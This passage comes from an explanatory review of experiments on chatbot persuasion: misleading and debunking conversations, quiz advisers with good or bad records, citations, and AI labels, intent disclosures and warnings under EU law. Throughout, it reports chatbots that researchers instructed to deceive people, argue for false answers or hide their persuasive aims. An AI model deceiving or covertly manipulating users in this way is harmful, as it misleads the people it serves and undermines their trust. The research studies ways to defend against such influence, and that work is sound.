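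The rating scale explains some of this gap. Starting belief averaged 55 out of 100, so the average person had more room to fall than to rise. If starting beliefs followed a bell curve with the spread that the published effects imply, about a third of the promoting group started above 60 and could not rise by 40 points, while only about a tenth of the debunking group started too low to fall by 40. Among people with enough room, roughly 10% of the promoting group and 18% of the debunking group would have shifted that far. That gap is smaller but still substantial, and debunking also produced more of the large shifts in the fourth experiment.

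After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the promoting conversations.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage, and people who were misled and then corrected did end up believing the theory less than when they began. But people who had only talked with the debunking chatbot ended up about 12 or 13 points below their starting belief. The misled and corrected group therefore believed the theory more than they would have after a debunking conversation alone, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. They may have kept believing some of the false case, or the correction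 may have been less thorough because it addressed particular claims rather than the whole theory.

The conditions for correction were also close to ideal. The correction came immediately, participants had just confirmed that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims, and the correcting model had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. Someone misled at home would have none of this unless they already suspected something. The researchers could not ethically leave people misinformed, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without the correction.

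Correcting one false belief may not help people recognise the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026) reports that conversations of this kind lowered belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting ability to recognise it.

The evidence suggests that truth has a modest advantage over falsehood in causing large changes of mind and a bigger one in what people are willing to share, but none in average belief. Jones and colleagues found no advantage for truth in quiz advice either. The clearest advantage came from how the models behaved, when GPT-4o was instructed to be truthful or GPT-5.2 declined to mislead. Model behavior may also favor truth in ordinary use. In trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that conversations with AI strengthened true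 beliefs and weakened false ones as much as searching the internet did. Nobody had told those chatbots to promote a falsehood. When GPT-4o had been told to do so, the people discussing chemtrails and moon landings with it had no way to see those instructions.

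## An adviser that is always wrong

People who can't see a chatbot's instructions might still learn from experience whether to believe it. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave people five conversations in a row with the same adviser, instead of the usual single conversation. For some participants, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four.

### Four questions to learn from and a fifth to test

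The researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. Each had one correct answer, which people often get wrong. For example, a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its tenth-day size on day nine, not day five. When 90 students tried the questions, they scored 47% on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and their average confidence was 64%.

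In the main experiments, participants answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with the adviser. In the first three experiments, the researchers used GPT-4.5 as the adviser, instructed it to argue for an assigned answer, and allowed it to make things up. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

On the first four questions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with each person's original answer on two of the four, so nobody could judge it by how often it agreed with them. After each conversation, participants answered the question again. Some then saw the correct answer, and others did not.

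The fifth question tested what people had learned. The adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, regardless of its earlier record, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side. Unsure people might switch anyway, so Jones and colleagues estimated a chance rate of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's original confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At this rate, someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain would never switch.

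| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched: adviser right on all four earlier questions | Switched: right on two | Switched: right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
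| One the participant was confidently right about (third experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed an adviser that had been right four times far more often than one that had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, they followed both equally readily.

The groups were small. The first experiment had 123 participants and the second 128. The third had 420 in eight groups of 39 to 61, and only four of those groups had conversations. All the participants were undergraduates at one American university, aged 21 on average. If each group in the third experiment had about 50 people, the 46-point gap with feedback has a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 63 points. Without feedback, the adviser with the bad record did 10 points better, but the interval runs from a 30-point lead for that adviser to a 10-point lead for the other. People may have learned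 a little without feedback, but much less than with it.

In the third experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question. Participants had started with the right answer, with an average confidence of 95%, but 67% of those whose adviser had a perfect record until then abandoned it. Feedback had taught them that the adviser was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong.

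Feedback also only partly protected people who knew little about the question. In a quiz with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Yet 61% of participants in the first experiment sided with an adviser they had seen fail four times, compared with a chance rate of about 40%. The same group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

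People may have learned from the adviser's record without paying much attention to its arguments. In the third experiment, half the groups saw messages that named the supposedly correct answer but gave no reasons. With feedback, 25% followed these messages if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people treat an adviser partly as a signal with a known success rate, and that conversation adds persuasion on top.

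### Why trust began high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than build it up. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with the adviser that was always wrong followed it 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth, as they saw its mistakes. In the second, where nobody saw the correct answers, how often people followed it didn't change reliably from question to question. By the end, they followed it about as often as others had followed an adviser they knew had been right every time.

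This conclusion fits people who have no firm opinion of their own. They followed the adviser about nine times in ten without any evidence that it was reliable, so a good record could raise that rate only slightly. A good record did earn trust from people who were confident in their own answer. Without feedback, 44% of them switched, compared with 67% after seeing that the adviser had been right four times.

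People also noticed some errors without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. On the first four questions of the second experiment, which participants felt sure about, those who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They were evidently rejecting some of the false arguments. But by the fifth question, participants trusted both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

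Even with feedback, people whose adviser had always been wrong could not tell whether it was making honest errors or had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. In the first experiment's exit survey, they rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest errors is wrong more or less at random, while one instructed to mislead can be accurate until it reaches the question its operator cares about.

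### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether true answers were easier to argue for by combining 677 disagreements, from all four experiments, in which the chatbot's earlier record could not have influenced the result. Arguing for the right answer helped the chatbot more when people were more confident. When people were 50% confident, the chatbot was only about one percentage point more successful arguing for the right answer than for a wrong one. When they were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points.

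Almost all of this came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chatbot's estimated success fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Someone who is sure of a correct answer probably knows something that conflicts with a false argument. This also explains the lack of a truth advantage on the fifth question of the first two experiments, where average confidence was just over 20%.

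Confidence is a poor safeguard, though. Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability scored better on those subjects but were no harder to persuade. People who liked to think hard were slightly harder to persuade.

Some of the truth advantage came from conversations in which the chatbot conceded. GPT-4.5 sometimes did this when it had to defend an answer that made no sense, including in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue that the sourdough starter was half grown on day five. Without the conversations in which it conceded, the overall truth advantage was just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, conceded in none of 702 conversations,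 partly because the sourdough question had been removed. A model that sticks to its instructions will probably give users fewer clues that it is defending a wrong answer.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment had 386 participants, recruited online in the United States and aged 37 on average. Some got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all questions, including those where the adviser agreed with them, people's final answers matched the chatbot's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%.

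People were more likely to follow a chatbot with a good record, but a good record had no clear effect for human advisers. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed a chatbot that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Poor explanations may be the reason. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend a randomly assigned answer, which about half the time was not the one they had chosen. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Feedback could show that such an adviser had given the right answer, but the explanation would still have given people little reason to trust the adviser.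 Because the experiment compared a chatbot with amateurs, it provides little evidence about how people would respond to a physics teacher.

Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked with the chatbot correctly said that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a person does not explain why people followed it.

### A quiz with money at stake

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so some may have followed the adviser to save effort. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did pay for correct answers. Of the 1,242 people in the main study, 888 took a ten-question quiz on trivia, common misconceptions and future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, software randomly assigned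 the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the incorrect one.

| Quiz takers | Average score, truthful persuasion | Average score, deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone scored 70.2%. Compared with them, Claude raised scores by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered them by 15.1 points when it was deceptive. With equal numbers of truthful and deceptive questions, people who used Claude averaged 68.8%, so it gave them no overall benefit.

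Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by more than truthful persuasion raised it, but there were also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Without help, about 30% of answers would have been wrong, and truthful persuasion corrected the equivalent of 41% of those (12.2/29.8). About 70% would have been right, and deceptive persuasion spoiled the equivalent of 22% of those (15.1/70.2). By this measure truthful persuasion had the advantage, which agrees with Jones and colleagues' results if people who were right also tended to be more certain.

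A smaller follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5, compared with people who answered alone.

The quiz also provides the best evidence that people can become warier through their own knowledge. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 points per question, from roughly 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. When it argued for right answers, the share did not reliably decline. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments were less likely to follow it afterwards (60.5% compared with 72.6%).

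If these people had just known more, they would have followed any persuader less often, but Liu and colleagues found no such difference among people paired with humans. A likelier explanation is that someone who is sure of an answer can use it to check the adviser without outside help. Jones and colleagues' students did not do this, perhaps because they had fewer questions and no money at stake. Even in the quiz, people learned slowly. After nine questions, Claude's false arguments still led them to wrong answers more often than the roughly 30% of the time they answered wrongly on their own.

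### Length and confident wording

When people can't check an answer, they have to judge it by how it looks. Claude wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and more often used words such as "completely". Liu and colleagues estimate that this emphatic wording accounts for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8 points over humans. Length had no clear effect once they allowed for this wording. These are correlations, so a controlled experiment is better evidence.

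*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people saw a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the questions were hard enough that the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

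The researchers used a score called AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

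In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. People were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the shortest version, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version).

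Wording also strongly affected people's confidence in an answer, which was lower when the answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". People were better at judging whether an answer was right when this wording matched the model's internal confidence. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because people who doubted the model's answer had no better one.

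A small study complicates the finding on length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning problems. The professionals caught an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. When the answer was right, they judged it correctly 71% to 81% of the time. A medium-length answer may give readers enough reasoning to find the error, but not so much that they miss it. However, only seven answers were wrong, or two or three at each length if they were evenly divided, so the difference may come from the particular problems. The researchers also planted each error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, which is easier to notice than an invented fact.

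### Citations that nobody opens

A list of sources should help people check an answer, but it can also make the answer look reliable to people who don't check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. For some participants, the citations were random links from other people's questions.

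Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their estimates make this uncertain. Relevant citations added 0.39 points, and random ones added 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. With some 870 answers in the random group, a gain that small could be due to chance.

Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, although they could see the web address just by moving the mouse over a number. When they did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But seeing an irrelevant link did not noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's next answers. As in the advice experiments, people marked down the single answer but kept trusting its source.

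A much larger experiment found that people trusted false references as much as real ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly about public policy. References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between valid links and broken or invented ones.

An increase of 0.091 is tiny. References raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration or taxes. People may already have had views on those last three subjects that a link could not change. Li and Aral changed only an answer's references, so their experiment shows that people miss bad links, but not that bad links make false claims believable.

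Newer work suggests that the benefit depends on how easily people can see the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window with the steps and results behind a claim about a dataset. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with computer code or no explanation. They also rated correct claims as more accurate with the citations than with no explanation. Data analysis is a favourable case, though, because the window can show all the evidence for a claim, whereas the evidence for a claim about crime or pensions may be in a long report.

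In the largest recent test, feedback also had a much stronger effect than any of these cues. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with sources, with various signs of the chatbot's confidence, or with neither. The sources and confidence signs had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but it disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

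People also interpret confidence signs differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed people beforehand, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

### Subjects where nobody marks the answers

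A programmer finds out within seconds whether a chatbot's code runs. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback is often late, unclear or missing. Bad advice about savings may take years to show. A job application can fail for many reasons, so an applicant learns little from a rejection about how good the chatbot's help was. Many historical and political disputes are never settled.

Political advice is especially hard to check against results. A voter who supports a new tram line after talking with a chatbot may learn five years later that it lost money, but that does not show which of the chatbot's claims were false, or whether the city would have been better off without the line. The debate experiments showed that the conversation itself is a poor substitute for feedback, and even marking every claim true or false would not reveal one-sided framing.

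A real chatbot is also unlikely to be wrong four times in a row. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 85%, and a user learns the correct answer to 20 questions. The better chatbot has a 74% chance of making at most one mistake, and the worse one has an 18% chance. Many people would need far more than 20 marked answers to tell the two apart, and they would get hardly any from political questions.

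Users could instead test a chatbot on subjects they know well and then decide whether to trust it on others. This would expose a chatbot that is generally careless, but not one that is accurate about everything except the subject on which its operator wants to influence them. The students who gave up correct answers after four rounds of good advice show how a good record could lead users to accept such a chatbot's wrong advice. But the students' questions were all of a similar kind, and nobody has tested whether trust earned by good recipes or working code carries over to advice on how to vote.

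## Labels, warnings and statements of intent

People rarely learn which of a chatbot's claims were wrong, and they can't see its instructions. The obvious remedy is a notice stating that they are talking with an AI, that AI models can be instructed to persuade, or what this particular chatbot is meant to persuade them of. In experiments from 2026, these three kinds of notice had very different effects.

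### The same chatbot with three notices

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6-terra. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and the software running it had no record of which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.

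The control group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw an identity label, a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge explaining that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to mention this aim, named the position it would argue for, and quoted part of the system prompt. Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point above and below the messages during the chat.

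| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said afterwards that they had talked with an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreed that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

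The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the labelled and unlabelled groups differed by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. That interval rules out a benefit of more than about 2 points, so this is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone.

The label failed because almost everyone already knew the information on it. Nearly everyone remembered the label afterwards, so they had not overlooked it.

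The intent disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2), or roughly half. The true proportion may be higher, because the 12.6-point shift without the disclosure includes any change that the chatbot didn't cause. If support would have risen by 2 points without the chatbot, the disclosure reduced the chatbot's own effect from 10.6 points to 3.8, or by 64%.

This supports the idea that a notice works when it reveals an unknown intention, although people who saw no notice already had some suspicion. They leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, with an average of 4.6 where 4 is neutral. The notice confirmed this suspicion and also revealed the chatbot's method and its orders to hide its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these disclosures together, so it is unknown which mattered most. The concealment alone could have put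 people off, since a speaker with orders to hide its purpose seems less trustworthy than one that simply has a purpose.

Some of the reduction may also come from people underreporting how much their opinions changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded.

### What European law requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their label on Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after their survey closed. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Companies can leave it out if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing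 with an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The duty covers what the system is, not what it is trying to do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe the required content of a chatbot's notice as its "artificial, non-human nature". A chatbot must also disclose this when asked, but the guidelines add no similar duty to answer questions about its aims. They come closest to requiring disclosure of intent for AI agents, which must also reveal the person on whose behalf they act. An agent working for a campaign would have to name the campaign but not the opinion it was trying to spread.

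The European Commission interprets the labelling exception for obvious cases narrowly. The exception applies only when there is almost no doubt that a person is talking to a chatbot, and not to systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others who may find this less obvious. So if 98% of people recognise a chatbot without a label, many will see a label that gives them no new information.

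The experiment shows only that the label is a poor defence against persuasion by a chatbot that people already recognise as an AI. The label may still help against impersonation and fraud, which the guidelines are also meant to prevent. Someone who gets a phone call from a convincing synthetic voice may badly need to know that it is an AI.

The slanted writing assistants would probably not need even this notice, because the guidelines list text auto-completion among the systems that don't interact directly with people.

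Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on a different EU law, the regulation on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to be identifiable as such, to name their sponsors, and to explain any targeting based on personal data. It does not cover chatbots. Extending its approach to them would keep the identity label and add a disclosure of intent.

### A warning about language models in general

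An intent disclosure requires someone to know and admit what the chatbot is for. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't require this information. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may stress one side of an issue.

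In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. This fall could be due to chance, and the interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points.

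Measured in points, the warnings removed 2.1 on average, compared with 6.8 for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter than a half. The two calculations weight the studies and topics differently, and a percentage can be large where there was little persuasion to remove. The changes without a warning also include some drift, because people with extreme opinions tend to give more moderate answers the second time. The warnings may therefore have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures imply. The safest conclusion is that the warnings helped, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is calculated.

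The first study measured people's views partly by asking them which of two charities should get $100, one opposed to gentrification and one in favour of zoning reform. That decision was only one of five items, but it was less hypothetical than an opinion rating, which gives the study an advantage over most research on notices.

In the second study, some people read a warning that also said which side the model would argue for. This warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general one, so naming the side had no detectable added effect. The study could have missed a difference of up to roughly 3 points either way. But the result makes sense, because an openly persuasive chatbot's first message already shows which side it is on. Naming the side should help more when the chatbot argues covertly, but nobody has tested that.

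### Training people instead of warning them

A warning takes seconds to read, while the role-play tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested takes about 15 minutes. Chatbots succeeded with 48.2% of the people who took the tutorial, compared with 59.4% of those who watched a video instead.

| What the chatbot wanted | Succeeded after the video | Succeeded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% |
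| Money for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| The choice of a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |

None of the three differences is statistically significant on its own. People who took the tutorial said they had learned more about AI, but neither this knowledge nor their trust in AI statistically explained why they resisted more. The tutorial evidently made them harder to persuade, but they rated themselves no better at realising when AI was influencing them.

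The success rates suggest that the tutorial made people warier in general, but the amounts they gave suggest that it made them warier mainly of the chatbot with no cause, as they should be. Those who donated to the charity gave more after the tutorial ($72 compared with $63), and those who paid the chatbot with no cause gave less ($43 compared with $61). Counting people who gave nothing as zero, the average donation to the charity rose slightly, from about $47 to $50, while the average payment to the other chatbot fell from about $20 to $11. This pattern may not be real, because only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot with no cause. All the participants also knew that they would not lose real money.

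### Warnings that protect a mistaken belief

The main objection to warnings is that they may weaken true messages as much as false ones. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, most of what GPT-5.6-terra told people was accurate, so the disclosure mainly reduced the influence of true claims.

A smaller change of opinion isn't necessarily a loss. A campaign's chatbot presents the facts that suit the campaign, and someone who knows this has good reason to change their mind less than they would after hearing the same facts from a neutral source. In the tram example, a 30% rise in passengers is weaker evidence for the tram if the speaker would have kept quiet about a fall. There is also no agreed right answer on policies like the flat tax, so nobody can tell whether people who resisted ended up with better opinions.

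The objection is stronger when the chatbot is correcting a mistake. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that every job taken by an immigrant is one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1, instructed to persuade without making anything up, tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs in three exchanges.

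Beforehand, one group saw nothing and another read that AI can be biased despite efforts to make it balanced. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Democrats read about conservative sources and Republicans about progressive ones. One of these two groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, and read about his donations and public statements.

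| What people read beforehand | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4) | Reduction in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) |

The strongest message cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%, so about one person in eight kept at least some of a belief they would otherwise have dropped. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, it also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots.

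Economists' consensus is less certain than a fact about chemtrails, and some economists would defend a few of the six beliefs. Even so, the messages made it harder for a chatbot instructed to be truthful to correct people.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice about bias in general had no detectable effect. The published estimates are consistent with anything from a 17% reduction in persuasion to a 12% increase. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which also named no side, reduced persuasion by 46%. The wording probably explains much of the gap. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as a flaw that companies try to fix, whereas Orchinik and Rand's raised the possibility that somebody had told the model to persuade, and people seem to forgive a flaw more easily than an attempt to persuade them. The studies also differed in their topics, models and measures, so an experiment that varied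 only the wording would be better evidence.

### Scepticism and discernment

General scepticism means believing everything less. Discernment means telling true claims from false ones. Researchers can measure it as

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims.

Suppose a reader rates true claims at 70 out of 100 for accuracy and false ones at 50. Their discernment is the difference, 20. After a warning, they rate true claims at 60 and false ones at 40. They believe the false claims less, but their discernment is still 20 because both ratings fell by the same amount. If the warning had lowered only the rating for false claims, to 40, discernment would have risen to 30.

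Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used this measure for written claims. They asked 749 Americans to rate true and false claims from 1 to 7. Some had first read a briefing on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, with a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false.

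The briefing widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 for claims on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1 in every group, so the briefing did not make people cynical.

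The reminder may be important. Guo and colleagues also tested the briefing on language models playing human readers. Without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash's belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false claims did not fall. The briefing had apparently made the model discount persuasive language, which also appears in true claims. With the reminder, its belief in true claims rose and its belief in false claims fell. The human participants showed no such harm even without the reminder.

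None of the experiments with warnings about chatbots can measure discernment in this way, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued only for the economists' view and the policy debates had no right answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

The missing experiment would combine a warning with the design of the conspiracy study, in which the same model argued for a false theory with some people and against it with others. Researchers would randomly choose both the side and whether the person saw a warning, and use the same wording for both sides. The gain in discernment would be

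gain = (*F*₀ − *F*₁) − (*T*₀ − *T*₁),

where *F* is how far false persuasion moves belief in the wrong direction, *T* is how far true persuasion moves it in the right direction, and the subscripts stand for no warning (0) and a warning (1).

GPT-4o with its standard safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against them. A warning that halved both effects would prevent about 6.0 points of harm but lose about 6.5 points of benefit. The net effect would be slightly harmful, even though the warning would count as a success in any study that tested only one side.

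Such a study would have to be large because it would measure a difference between two differences. If opinions vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, researchers would need roughly 5,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. They should also include neutral conversations with and without the warning, to see how often the warning makes people suspicious of a chatbot that isn't steering them.

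Warnings may weaken well-supported corrections less than they weaken political persuasion, but the evidence is slight. In the debunking experiments, the chatbot had about 17% less effect when people were told its aim. Both that drop and the apparent contrast with political persuasion could be due to chance.

Even a warning that improves discernment might do more harm than good if honest corrections are much more common than false persuasion. Suppose a warning reduces persuasion by 6 points in each false conversation and by 2 points in each true one. Someone who has more than three true conversations for every false one would be worse off with the warning.

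### Why notices did less for shoppers and writers

The "Sponsored" label had little measurable effect on which books people chose, and the warnings about slanted writing assistants had none. Several explanations are possible, and they can be compared with the results for all the notices:

| Notice | Told people something new? | Was there something to argue with? | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
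| AI label | Hardly | Yes | None |
| Intent disclosure | Yes | Yes | About half removed |
| General warning about persuasion | Probably | Yes | A quarter to a half removed |
| Notice about bias in general | A little | Yes | None detected |
| Claim of bias towards the other party | Yes | Yes | 23% to 28% removed |
| "Sponsored" label and warning | Yes | Not much | Little, possibly none |
| Warning about a writing assistant | Yes | Not much | None detected |

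The AI label apparently failed because it told people nothing new. New information isn't always enough, though, since the notices for shoppers and writers provided it and still failed.

It is plausible, but only weakly supported, that people also have to want to resist. Shoppers and essay writers had little reason to, and people may be more protective of their political opinions. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100, and the disclosure still worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no larger effect among strong partisans or people most hostile to the other party, who should have had the most reason to resist.

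There is more evidence that people argue back. Disclosing the chatbot's intent doubled the share of people who openly disagreed with it, and those who saw the disclosure also reported arguing more in their heads. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message led people to write and argue more, but did not make them more dismissive than before. People can easily object to a claim about taxes, but they have little to say against a novel they haven't read. When a writing assistant suggests how to continue their sentence, they can only accept or ignore the suggestion.

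The evidence doesn't establish that arguing caused people's resistance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing after measuring opinions, so people who resisted for some other reason may have remembered themselves as more argumentative. Most of those who saw the disclosure never openly disagreed. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that self-reported knowledge of the topic made no difference, although knowing more should have given people more to argue with. A direct test would show everyone the intent disclosure but let only half reply to the chatbot. If arguing back matters, the disclosure should protect those who can't reply less.

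People may not need counterarguments to resist persuasion. Someone who distrusts a campaign's chatbot can give its claims less weight and stay close to their earlier opinion. A shopper choosing among five unknown novels can't do this, because they have no earlier opinion of the books. This explanation fits the book experiment but not the writing experiments, where many people must already have had views on the death penalty.

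The results may also depend on what researchers measured. Shoppers picked a real book, while most participants in the political studies only moved a slider, which makes it easy to appear independent. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that 24 people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it could read their heart rate, though their opinions moved just as far. But the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue could explain the lower ratings.

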